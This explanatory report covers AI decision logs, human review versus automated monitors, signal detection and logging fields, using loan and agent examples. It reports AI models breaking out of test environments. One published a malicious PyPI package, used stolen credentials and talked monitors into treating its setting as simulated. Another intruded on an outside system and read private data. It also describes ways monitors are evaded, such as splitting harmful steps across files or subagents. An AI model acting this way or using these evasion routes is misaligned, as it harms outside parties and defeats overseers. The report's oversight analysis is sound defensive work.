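# Automated monitoring of AI decision logs, and stronger oversight for AI systems that keep learning

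## Decision logs, human review and systems that keep learning

A decision log records what an AI system received, decided and did, when each event happened, and which version of the system was running. Organisations keep these logs for systems that decide on credit, job applications, medical images or trades, sometimes because the law requires it. They also keep them for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a browser, a code editor or a payment service. In human review, a person examines a decision before or after it takes effect, often with the log as the only evidence, and has the power to change the decision or stop the system.

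### One loan application

Suppose a woman applies online to a bank for an $8,000 loan. Her form and a credit bureau report supply the input: her income, her debts, how long she has held her job, and two late payments in the past year. A statistical model turns the input into a score, an estimated 12% chance that she will fail to repay. A rule then turns the score into a decision. The bank lends only when the score is below 10%, so the system refuses the loan and tells her within seconds.

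The system also writes an entry in the decision log with the application number, the time, the input as the model received it, the score, the cut-off, the decision and the model version. At that point, no employee may have looked at the case. A reviewer who opens the entry a week later might find that one of the late payments belongs to another customer with the same name, correct the input and reverse the refusal. Because the entry records the input, score and cut-off separately, the reviewer can also tell whether a mistake came from a bad record, a bad model or a cut-off that the bank set too low.

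Lending of this sort is already common. Upstart is an American company whose AI models assess borrowers for banks, credit unions and investors. By its own figures, 91% of loans in the first half of 2026 needed no human intervention on its part. It counted 983,370 loans and credit-line draws in those six months, or about 5,400 a day. The percentage leaves out the credit-line draws, and for car loans and home-equity lines it covers the process only as far as approval. It also covers only loans that were made, so it excludes refused applicants like the woman above. Only about one rate inquiry in five led to a loan, and the rest include both people the system rejected and people who declined an offer.

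### The transcript of an agent

Unlike the loan entry, which records one decision, an agent's log has to record a sequence of actions. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines a transcript as the complete record of one attempt at a task, including outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. A tool call is a request from the agent to another program, for example to search a database or send a payment.

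If the same bank used an agent to check applicants' incomes, one transcript might run as follows:

1. The agent receives the instruction to confirm the applicant's income.
2. It calls the document store and gets back two payslips.
3. It notes in its reasoning that the payslips come from different employers.
4. It calls the e-mail tool and asks the applicant for a letter from her present employer.
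5. It opens the letter she sends.
6. It calls the application database and changes her monthly income from $2,900 to $3,400.
7. It reports that it has confirmed the income.

A reviewer who read only the last line would see a finished task. If the agent misread the letter at step 5, the wrong figure went into the database at step 6 and will go from there into the loan model's input. Anthropic says agents are harder to test than systems that answer once, partly because mistakes can spread from step to step and compound.

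Suppliers divide the record in different ways. In *Tracing*, part of OpenAI's developer documentation, a "trace" covers the steps within one turn of work, and a session with the agent can contain several turns. The trace records each step's inputs, outputs, duration and status. OpenAI's *Evaluate agent workflows* describes a trace as the end-to-end record of one run, including guardrails (automatic checks on the agent's work) and handoffs from one agent to another. A customer's dealings with an agent may therefore span several traces, and a reviewer who opens only one sees only part of those dealings.

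Even a complete transcript can mislead about results. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends its run by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. Similarly, a bank's log records a loan on the day it is made, but whether the borrower repays becomes clear only over months or years.

### Review before, during and after

A person can examine a decision at three different times, and what the person can still prevent depends on which it is.

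When a person reviews a decision before it takes effect, the system's output is only a proposal. If the system refuses an application, for example, the refusal waits in a queue, and the applicant hears nothing until an employee has confirmed or changed it. This can prevent a harm altogether, but it delays every case that needs review.

Supervision while the system runs means a person watches decisions or an agent's steps as they happen and can pause or stop them. Some of these will have taken effect before the supervisor reacts. In the income check, a supervisor who noticed the misreading at step 5 could stop the agent before it changed the database, but could not recall the e-mail already sent.

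A reviewer who checks a decision afterwards has only the log to work from. She can reverse the refusal, compensate the applicant or have the system corrected, but the applicant has already gone some days without the money. When there are many decisions, reviewers usually read a sample. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, accepts sampling as practical but warns that harm may have occurred by the time anyone looks, and that people whose cases fall outside the sample may suffer errors that nobody notices.

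Sources draw these distinctions differently. The EDPS uses "real-time" oversight for the period in which a person can still step in before an output takes effect, so the term covers prior review as well as live supervision. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also uses the term real-time oversight, and adds a "systemic" layer in which developers look at many cases over days or weeks and retrain or redesign the system. In its radiology example, a radiologist corrects the AI-generated report on one patient, while a system designer looks for a decline across many scans. Later review can therefore reveal problems that earlier review cannot, such as a difference in refusal rates between two groups of applicants, which becomes visible only across many entries. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* lists human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and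 human-in-command as approaches to oversight. These terms describe the person's role more than the moment of review.

Whenever a review takes place, the reviewer needs the power to act. The EDPS defines human oversight as including the ability to intervene, and cites a 2020 case where that ability was missing. Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

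### Monitors, flags and their errors

An automated monitor is software that reads the decision log and flags entries that may show harm, error or a breach of rules. A flag sent to a person is called an alert. For the loan system, a simple monitor could compare the late payments in each entry with the credit bureau's file and flag every mismatch. Gaube and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in a hospital, where software flags possible misdiagnoses and a senior radiologist audits the decisions.

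The same paper treats monitoring as signal detection, in which an observer gathers cues until the evidence is strong enough to justify stepping in. The observer, human or software, can flag or miss a harmful entry, and can flag or pass a harmless one. The table shows all four outcomes for an invented log of 10,000 entries, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Monitor flags the entry | Monitor leaves it unflagged |
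|---|---|---|
| Harmful entry (100) | 80 correct flags | 20 misses |
| Harmless entry (9,900) | 198 false alarms | 9,702 correctly passed |

The detection rate is the share of harmful entries that the monitor flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless entries that it flags, 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged entries that are harmful, 80 out of 278, or about 29%. About seven in ten flags are mistaken even though the false alarm rate is only 2%, because harmless entries outnumber harmful ones by 99 to one.

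Which error matters more depends on the work. The EDPS contrasts a bank that annoys a customer by wrongly flagging a legitimate payment as fraud with a clinic that fails to detect a breast cancer. In a real log, nobody knows the left-hand column of the table in advance, so an organisation has to estimate how many entries are harmful from cases that people have checked. Anthropic lists the lack of known correct answers as a weakness of monitoring in live use.

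### Frozen, retrained and continuously learning systems

The loan entry includes the model version because another version may decide the same case differently. A frozen system does not change until its maker installs a new version. If the woman applied in March and again in September with identical data, a frozen model would give her 12% both times.

Many makers retrain their systems at intervals, and between installations such a system behaves like a frozen one. The bank might collect recent loans whose outcomes it now knows, train a new version on them and install it in June. The September score could then be 9%, enough to turn the refusal into a loan, and a reviewer would see a new version number in the second entry.

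A self-learning system is one whose behaviour keeps changing after release because of what it encounters in use, whether through its weights, memory or tools. An update is any change that alters later decisions, whether a person or the system makes it. When a system changes continuously, there is no installation date to look for. Its estimate for the same applicant could fall from 12% to 9% over a few weeks as other people's applications and repayments come in, even though no employee released a new version.

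Weights are the numbers inside a model, set by training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further, usually on a smaller and more specific set of examples, and changes its weights. Memory is information that a system stores during use and reads later, so an agent's behavior can change over time even if its weights stay the same.

Two different results from the same task are weak evidence that a system has learned anything. Anthropic notes that agents' behavior varies from one run to the next, and calculates that an agent with a 75% chance of success on each attempt will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

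Freezing a system does not keep its decisions good, either. Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, its behaviour, or how well its decisions fit the world, and the last of these can happen without any change in the model. On 30 June 2026, Upstart's published index of the economy's effect on repayment stood at about 1.50, meaning that economic conditions added roughly 50% to the risk on a personal loan compared with the baseline of 1.0. A frozen model fitted to baseline conditions, with no correction for the economy, would have kept scoring applicants too favourably. Retraining can disrupt a system, but it can also repair it. Upstart expects its more recent loans to meet their target returns after a run of weaker ones, and credits this partly to newer models, along with more cautious lending and a steadier economy.

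### Two claims about oversight

One argument is that human review of logs often needs to be paired with an automated monitor. According to Anthropic's guide, people who read transcripts catch subtle problems that automated checks miss, but the work takes a lot of time, covers cases unevenly and does not scale. A monitor can check every entry, but it also misses problems and raises false alarms, which take up the same reviewers' time. The case for a monitor therefore depends on its error rates and on what happens to its alerts.

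Another claim is that oversight should be stronger where a system keeps learning and more is at stake. Strength here means the oversight level, which is the set of controls an organisation applies to a system: logging, monitoring, review, approval of updates and the power to stop it. A system can have some of these controls without the others. For example, an agent could have excellent records but no working stop button. The companion report on agents in Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists auditability, runtime assurance, interruptibility and human oversight as separate principles.

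Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which helps explain why the claim covers both learning and stakes. The stakes largely determine how severe the harm would be, and learning makes its likelihood harder to estimate because past performance came from a system that has since changed. The EDPS gives similar advice on a smaller scale when it recommends that reviewers sample more heavily where risk is high or confidence is low. One objection is that strict control of updates can also do harm if it keeps an outdated model in service after conditions have changed.

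The value of a test result connects the two claims. Before release, a maker can run thousands of tests and repeat them exactly without putting real users at risk, although Anthropic cautions that tests create false confidence if they do not resemble real use. The results stay informative for a frozen system as long as the cases it meets resemble the test cases, but if the system has changed since testing, it is uncertain how closely it resembles the version tested. Oversight then depends more on watching what the system does, which people and automated monitors can do through the decision log. Logs are in some respects worse evidence than tests, because the signals are noisy and problems reach users before anyone sees them. The maker can repeat the old tests on the changed system to recover some of the lost information, but if the system learns continuously, the new results also start to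 become outdated as soon as it returns to use.

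## When human review needs an automated monitor beside it

Reviewers who read a decision log catch only part of the harm in it. An automated monitor is worth adding when they miss too much of the harm or find it too late. This tends to happen when there are too many decisions to read, harm comes faster than a person can respond, harm is too rare for reviewers to stay alert, the evidence is spread across many entries, or the reviewers tend to agree with the system. Any one of these conditions can be enough, and a large system may meet several at once.

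### What random review catches

Suppose a system makes N decisions, a share p of them is harmful, and people review R entries picked at random. They will not recognise every harmful entry they open, so let d stand for their detection rate. The sample holds about R × p harmful entries, and the reviewers catch about

R × p × d

of them. The whole log holds N × p harmful entries, so the share of all harm that people catch is (R ÷ N) × d.

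In the invented log of 10,000 entries, 100 are harmful. If reviewers read 500 entries and recognise 80% of the harmful ones, they catch 500 × 0.01 × 0.8 = 4 and miss the other 96. Better training helps very little, since even perfect reviewers would catch only five. If the system's workload doubles and the number of reviewers stays the same, they still catch four harmful entries, now out of 200.

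The monitor described earlier flagged 278 entries in this log, 80 of them harmful. Reviewers who start with the flagged entries and again recognise 80% of the harmful ones will catch 64. Reading all the flagged entries leaves 222 of the 500 readings for a random sample of unflagged entries. Reviewers now catch sixteen times as many harmful entries as they would without the monitor, because about 29% of flagged entries are harmful, compared with 1% of the whole log. This calculation assumes that people read flagged entries as carefully as any others, but a long queue of false alarms can make them less careful.

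### Monitoring as signal detection

A single detection rate does not distinguish between the several ways a reviewer can fail. Gaube and colleagues, who treat monitoring as a signal detection task, set three preconditions for doing it well. The overseer must have the relevant information in time and in usable form. The overseer must then detect it, which a badly designed screen or fatigue can prevent, and interpret it correctly. A reviewer of the refused loan might never see the credit bureau's file, might open it but overlook the mismatched late payment, or might notice the mismatch but assume that the model had accounted for it.

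Signal detection theory also separates how different harmful and harmless entries look from how much evidence an observer wants before acting. If correct decisions cost nothing, the cheapest rule is to flag an entry when

P(evidence | harmful) ÷ P(evidence | harmless) > ((1 − p) ÷ p) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss).

The left-hand side is how much more likely the evidence would be in a harmful entry than in a harmless one. Say a false alarm wastes $10 of staff time and a miss costs $1,000. When 1% of entries are harmful, the right-hand side is 99 × 0.01, or about 1, so a reviewer should flag an entry if the evidence is even slightly more typical of harmful entries than of harmless ones. When 0.1% are harmful, the threshold rises to about 10. A sensible reviewer therefore requires stronger evidence as harm becomes rarer, and misses a larger share of it. Moving the threshold only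 trades misses against false alarms. To reduce both, an organisation needs better evidence or a more accurate way of judging it.

### Too many decisions to read

A lender with Upstart's volume of about 5,400 loans and draws a day would need 45 people to read every entry, not counting refusals. This assumes each entry takes four minutes and each person reads for eight hours a day without a break. Most organisations will review a sample instead, and the share of harm they catch will fall with the share of entries they review (R ÷ N).

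Volume also leads people to switch review off. In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user's permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by June 2026 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks. In those sessions R is close to zero, although the product still offers review. A monitor costs little enough per entry that it can read every command.

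### Harm that comes faster than a person can respond

In one test of hacking skill, Anthropic told its model Claude Mythos 5 that it was working in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python software. The package was online for about an hour. In that time it ran on 15 real systems, including a security company's scanner, and the model used credentials from that scanner to get further into the company's infrastructure. PyPI's automated security removed the package. Anthropic's staff learned of the incident on 24 July 2026, the day after they began reviewing old transcripts.

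Later review could not help the 15 systems. Anthropic lists real-time log monitoring among the measures that would have helped it find the problem sooner. An alert alone may still be too slow, because someone has to read it and decide what to do. When minutes matter, the monitor needs to be able to pause or block an action itself.

Financial regulators faced this problem before AI agents existed. Since January 2018, the EU's Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has required investment firms that trade by algorithm to run an automated surveillance system that checks their orders and transactions for signs of market manipulation and generates alerts. Separately, to detect disorderly trading as it happens, the trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk function must both monitor its trading in real time, and alerts must appear within five seconds of the event. Firms must also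 be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once.

The regulation therefore puts automated surveillance alongside people and lets those people stop the system. It also requires firms to review the surveillance system at least once a year, including how well it limits false alerts and missed cases. Trading is a favourable case because orders follow a standard format and the law describes many forms of manipulation. A firm knows roughly what its monitor should look for, whereas the supervisor of a general-purpose agent has no comparable list to work from.

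### Harm too rare for reviewers to stay alert

Anthropic's review covered 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had roughly a 4% chance of including any of the six. A reviewer might well read 20 such samples without seeing a serious case.

People also become worse at noticing incidents after long stretches without one. Gaube and colleagues point out that oversight often involves prolonged passive monitoring, which people are poorly suited to because they cannot stay vigilant for long.

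Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous commands when reviewing permission prompts. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers to use Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier (a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked) stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its rate did not fall as sessions grew longer.

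The decline may be due to boredom. Or testers who had seen 50 harmless prompts may have reasonably expected the next one to be harmless too, and so wanted stronger evidence before refusing. A monitor is a remedy in either case, because it does not tire and its maker can set its threshold according to how much harm a miss would do. However, the figures come from the company that sells the product. The testers were also working on code that was not their own, so they had less to lose than a developer who might delete a real database.

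### Evidence that lies across many entries

Some harm can't be seen in any single decision. Suppose a lender refuses 26% of women and 20% of men with similar finances. Each refusal may have a plausible reason. A program that compares the two rates over 1,000 women and 1,000 men would detect the gap, because one that large would arise by chance only about once in 700 times. A reviewer who reads 50 files from each group would typically find 13 refusals among the women and 10 among the men, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

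Gaube and colleagues list such aggregate signals, and signals scattered across several components of a system, among the main difficulties of monitoring. Traders can exploit the same weakness by placing large orders and cancelling them before they execute. This pattern may be an attempt to fake demand, but each order and each cancellation is ordinary by itself.

Agents can spread the evidence of a harmful action across several steps or even across transcripts. An agent might write a harmful script to a file, which looks like routine work, and run the file twenty steps later with a command that doesn't show its contents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that is told to judge the contents of such a file when the agent runs it. It also describes a problem with subagents, the helpers to which a main agent hands part of its task. In a subagent's transcript,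 the main agent's instruction appears where the user's request would normally be, so everything the subagent does seems to have the user's approval. Only someone who has both transcripts can tell whether the user asked for it.

A monitor helps here only if it analyzes the right set of entries together. One that scores each entry separately will miss a gap in refusal rates, just as a human reader does.

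### Reviewers who tend to agree with the system

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated system and so check less carefully. People may fail to act because the system raised no alarm, or follow its advice even when other evidence contradicts it. A reviewer with this bias has a low detection rate no matter how many entries she reads.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) is the broadest critique of human review. Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other official texts that call for people to oversee algorithms in the public sector. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasize that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". He compared these expectations with earlier research on how people use algorithmic advice and concluded that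 people cannot reliably do what any of the three approaches requires.

In some of the cases he cites, people deferred to algorithms. London police, for example, judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial, which raised detention rates. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explaining an algorithm's output did not reliably help, and in some studies it increased people's trust in wrong advice. Training reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it.

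Green's article surveys policies and reviews other people's studies, with no new experiment, and it covers predictive tools in government rather than present-day agents. It also reports evidence that supports human review. Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many errors made by a child welfare algorithm, and people do better when they must record their own judgement before they see the algorithm's. Green argues that if officials do not trust an algorithm without frequent overrides, they should improve it or stop using it, and that an agency should have to produce evidence that its form of oversight works and win public approval before adoption. He does not propose automated monitors as the answer. A monitor that nobody tests could give the same false reassurance that he sees in human review.

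The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals correct discriminatory AI advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could return or keep borrowed money. These people became the "applicants", and the researchers used their results to train models to predict who would work well or repay. A "generic" version, whose inputs included gender and nationality, strongly favoured men. A "fair" version left both out.

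The researchers then recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals and assigned them to decide without AI (460 people), with the fair AI (474) or with the generic AI (477). Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and earned money based on how one of the chosen applicants had performed. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

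The warning made no measurable difference. People followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. Without AI, participants somewhat favoured women. With the fair AI they no longer did, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women. The fair AI did not remove bias by nationality, partly because participants' own preferences influenced their choices as much with an AI as without one.

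Participants gave the AI's advice little weight. Even when it rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with roughly 50% if they had ignored the advice. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The problem for a review process is that participants were no more likely to reject the AI's advice when it was discriminatory, and they tended to follow it when it matched their own preferences. The researchers recommend regularly monitoring AI-assisted decisions for bias, which would have to cover the person's final choice as well as the AI's suggestion.

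Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts in live use; an earlier company figure was 93%. A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of careless review, because if 97% of commands are safe, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. The planted commands are better evidence, since every one should have been refused and 86% of testers approved. Users refuse more often when Claude presents a plan for a whole task, rejecting 39% of plans. Asking people fewer, larger questions may therefore recover some of the attention that constant prompts use up.

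### The scan of 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's search for further incidents in 2026 was an unusually large automated review, and it also shows how such a review can go wrong. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic began checking its own hacking tests. It scanned the 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, found three incidents by the next day, and published them on 30 July. It had managed to contact two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusions.

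Anthropic relied on what it calls an agentic search, in which an AI agent looks for relevant material, because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. It later reported that the search had missed a set of transcripts in which the AI also had internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems and had agreed to investigate. Scanning them revealed a fourth incident, from January 2026.

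The incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the model accidentally disabled its assigned target by giving it a conflicting network address. The model tried to abandon the task, but a flaw in the test set-up kept it running. It then broke into an outside party's system, gained administrator access and read one person's private information, stopping only when it used up its computing budget. Nobody at Anthropic knew about the incident until about seven months later.

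The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including all those from its Frontier Red Team (the group that tests its models for dangerous abilities), many tests unrelated to hacking, training runs and the logs of subagents. It first searched for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, which flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

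People could not have done this by reading the transcripts themselves. At one minute per transcript, a full-time reader would need about 77 years to get through the 9.2 million flagged ones alone, and the runs in the four incidents each lasted 10 to 34 hours. With so many transcripts and so few incidents, a first filter that discards 98% of the material was probably unavoidable.

Finding all four known incidents is a useful but small check on the scan, and the company already knew what those incidents looked like. A scan that detected only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The first stage searched for internet access, so it could miss transcripts with other kinds of harm. The second stage relied on a Claude model to judge transcripts of other Claude models, and it may share their blind spots. METR's investigation could supply a more independent check.

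The first search failed because it lacked a precondition that Gaube and colleagues call availability. The transcripts that mattered were never in the set, so a better reader would not have found them. An organisation that reports how many entries its monitor has checked should therefore also establish which entries exist.

### When a monitor adds little

A monitor adds less when decisions are few and each gets proper attention. A hospital committee might review 40 AI treatment proposals a month, two of them harmful, and recognise 90% of the harmful ones. It would then miss about one harmful proposal every five months. A monitor with an 80% detection rate and a 2% false alarm rate would catch most of those misses if its errors were independent of the committee's. It would also raise about one false alarm a month. Catching those misses might justify a cheap monitor where a miss could kill someone.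 But with only two dozen harmful cases a year, the hospital would struggle to find out whether the monitor performs that well, and a second specialist might be a better use of the money.

A monitor also fails when the log contains no recognisable sign of harm. If an applicant's payslip is a good forgery, the loan entry looks the same as an honest one. A monitor can compare the entry with the credit bureau's file, but if the error came from the bureau, the two will match. Detecting such cases requires more information, perhaps from the applicant or from later repayments, so a more powerful monitor reading the same log would not help.

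Sometimes people disagree about whether a sign in the log means harm. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis of the EU's main AI law, uses hiring as an example and asks whether an employer's overseer would have to accept the AI provider's interpretation of fairness. It argues that the "true" unbiased outcome is unstable for many of the judgements overseers have to make. A monitor can calculate that a system shortlists fewer women than men, but someone has to decide which differences are unfair. Until then, nobody can measure the monitor's detection rate, because there is no agreed set of harmful entries to check its results against.

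### Supplement or replacement

Anthropic's experiment gives the strongest figures in favour of replacing human reviewers with an automated monitor. The classifier blocked 800 dangerous commands that testers approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. Together they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, against 937 for the classifier alone. To gain that extra half a percentage point or so, every user would have to keep answering every prompt.

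Data from real use support the same conclusion, though less firmly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode, where the classifier decides. Another model graded the harm. Users had also chosen their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap. Human intervention can also introduce bias of its own, according to Green's evidence on judges and the Joint Research Centre's on recruiters and bankers.

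One reason to keep human reviewers is that automated monitors miss things. In an earlier test, Anthropic ran its classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the classifier let 17% through. In most of the misses that staff examined, it had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user who knows what she meant by "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) can quickly tell whether she consented. Anthropic concluded that auto mode should not simply replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. In August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default, it still advised users to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

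An agent's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the 2026 incidents, those that read the agent's reasoning after the event missed the PyPI case, because Claude Mythos 5 had argued persuasively that its surroundings were simulated. A person might have been persuaded too, but several copies of one monitor will tend to fail on the same transcript.

Gaube and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems, so providers of these systems cannot leave oversight entirely to software.

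Much of the disagreement comes from comparing monitors with different kinds of reviewer. There is fairly good evidence that a monitor does better than a user who clicks through dozens of prompts, and replacing the user seems justified in that case. No similar experiment here tests a monitor against a specialist who has enough time, knows the case and has a reason to care about the result. Claude Code's auto mode already divides the work along these lines. Its classifier handles individual actions, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

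Even where a monitor takes over routine checks, people need to keep reading some of the entries it did not flag, because its misses can only be found there. In the invented log, the random sample of 222 unflagged entries would contain on average fewer than one of the monitor's 20 misses, so reviewers would need many such samples to estimate with any confidence how much it overlooks.

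## What a decision log must record

Monitors and investigators can work only with what the system recorded at the time. One way to choose a log's fields is to ask, for each one, which questions they couldn't answer without it.

| Field | A question that nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|
| Time and case number | What happened first, and which entries belong to the same case? |
| Person or program making the request | Did this user have permission to use the system for this? |
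| Input, or a reference to a stored copy | Did both late payments belong to this applicant? |
| Output | Did the model give a bad score, or did the bank's rule refuse a good one? |
| Confidence | Was this a borderline case that a person should have seen? |
| System version | Which other applicants did the same faulty version refuse? |
| Memory state | Did a note the agent stored last week cause today's mistake? |
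| Tools used, with requests and replies | Did the agent misread the letter, or did it receive the wrong one? |
| Action taken | Did the payment go out, or did the system only propose it? |
| Monitor's result | Did a monitor pass this entry, or did none read it? |
| Reviewer's decision and reason | Did a person examine the case, and what did she change? |
| Later outcome | Did the borrower repay? |

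A log entry can save space by referring to the input instead of storing it, but the reference must lead to an unchanged copy of what the model received. Credit bureaus correct their files, so if the entry for the refused loan pointed to the bureau's live record, an investigator who opened it a year later might find one late payment instead of two and be unable to explain the score of 12%.

A decision log must record the system's confidence separately from its score. Two applicants can both have an estimated 12% chance of default, one with a plausible range of 11% to 13% and the other with a range of 5% to 25%. If the lender refuses applicants above 10%, the second might well deserve the loan, since their risk could be below the cut-off. An agent built on a language model may not provide a usable range, and its statement that it is sure doesn't measure its confidence because that statement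 is just more generated text.

The reviewer's entry should keep the system's original recommendation next to the reviewer's own choice. Otherwise nobody can measure how often reviewers correct the system, or whether they correct it more often for some groups than for others.

The outcome is the hardest field to fill. A refused applicant has no loan to repay, so the field stays empty for anyone the bank may have refused wrongly. The bank can fill part of the gap with other lenders' repayment data, or by lending to a small random share of the people it would normally refuse.

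Outsiders ask for these fields too. After Anthropic disclosed the first three break-ins by its models, US Rep. Casar's office asked in a follow-up letter which period, models and types of test the 141,006 reviewed runs covered, what the task prompts were, and what the models' reasoning showed. A company can answer most of these questions with a database search if its log entries record the time, model version, input and reasoning.

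### Two worked entries

Both entries below are invented. One records the refused loan, and the other records the step where the income-checking agent changed a figure in the bank's database.

| Field | Loan decision | Agent's step |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | Entry 48,211; 9 March 2026, 10:14:07 | Entry 48,390; 9 March 2026, 11:02:51; run 77, step 6 |
| Requested by | Online form, application 3057 | Income-check agent for the lending team, application 3061 |
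| Input | Stored copies of the form and the credit bureau file | Instruction to confirm income; stored copy of the employer's letter |
| Output | 12% chance of default; cut-off 10% | Request to set monthly income to $3,400 |
| Confidence | Range 9% to 15% | None available |
| Version | Credit model 4.2, lending rules 18 | Language model of 2 February, instructions 31 |
| Memory | None | Saved copy 902, notes from 14 earlier checks |
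| Tools | Credit bureau search; reply stored | Application database; reply "accepted" |
| Action | Refusal sent at 10:14:09 | Income changed from $2,900 to $3,400 |
| Monitor | Late-payment check did not run | Action monitor read the step, no flag |
| Reviewer | 16 March: reversed, one late payment belongs to another customer | 11 March: corrected to $3,040, agent misread the letter |
| Outcome | Loan made 17 March; no missed payment by 30 September | Credit score recalculated 11 March |

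The stored letter lets the reviewer of the agent's step see that the employer wrote $3,040. Without it, she would see only a plausible change that the database accepted. In the loan entry, the range runs from below the cut-off to above it, and the bank could have used that as a reason to send the case to a person before refusing.

The reviewer's decision and the outcome arrive days or months after the rest of the record. The system should add them as new entries that carry the original entry's number, and leave the original entry unchanged.

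### Traffic that no monitor read

The monitor's result is easy to leave out because an entry without a flag looks harmless, but a missing flag may only mean that the monitor was off. Anthropic found such a gap in its own safeguards and disclosed it in a risk report on 14 August 2026.

The gap was in the company's human feedback platforms, where contractors chat with its models and rate the answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the classifiers that should block help with biological weapons did not run on this traffic from May 2025 until April 2026. About 50,000 people generated roughly 133 million exchanges in that time. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so reviewers received no flags. A blogger's reading of the 186-page report, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk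 Report* (2026), also describes an eleven-month gap that Anthropic had not noticed earlier.

Anthropic could check the raw transcripts later because they still existed. It ran Claude Sonnet 5 over everything the contractors had written, which marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served both harmless and harmful ends.

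Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk. The check is weakest for the red-teaming group. Anthropic says a malicious person could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors, and that person's questions would have looked like normal red-teaming. If 5% of the 378 transcripts had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about one time in five.

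Anthropic also raised its February assessment of the risk from its models from "very low" to "low", and wrote that other unknown gaps of this kind now seem more likely. The commentator Zvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company published much that it did not have to disclose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post about its hacking-test incidents, describes extending after-the-event monitoring to most other internal use of its leading agents.

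If the log had recorded "no monitor ran" for each unmonitored exchange, anyone who counted those entries would have seen the gap. The count has to come from outside the monitor, because a monitor whose logging is switched off can't record that fact.

### Recording the version of a system that keeps learning

A version number is usually enough to identify a frozen system, provided the maker keeps a copy of every version it has released. In a self-learning system, one version number can cover thousands of slightly different states. If the bank's credit model were self-learning, an investigator who reran the March application on the April model might get an approval, which would not explain the original refusal.

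Each entry therefore needs a pointer to the exact state that produced it, and engineers must be able to reload that state. For an agent, the state includes the weights, the memory and the instructions, which are the text the operator uses to tell a language model how to behave. If the agent had stored a note that a certain employer's letters give pay before tax, engineers would need the memory as it stood that morning to explain why the agent adjusted the figure.

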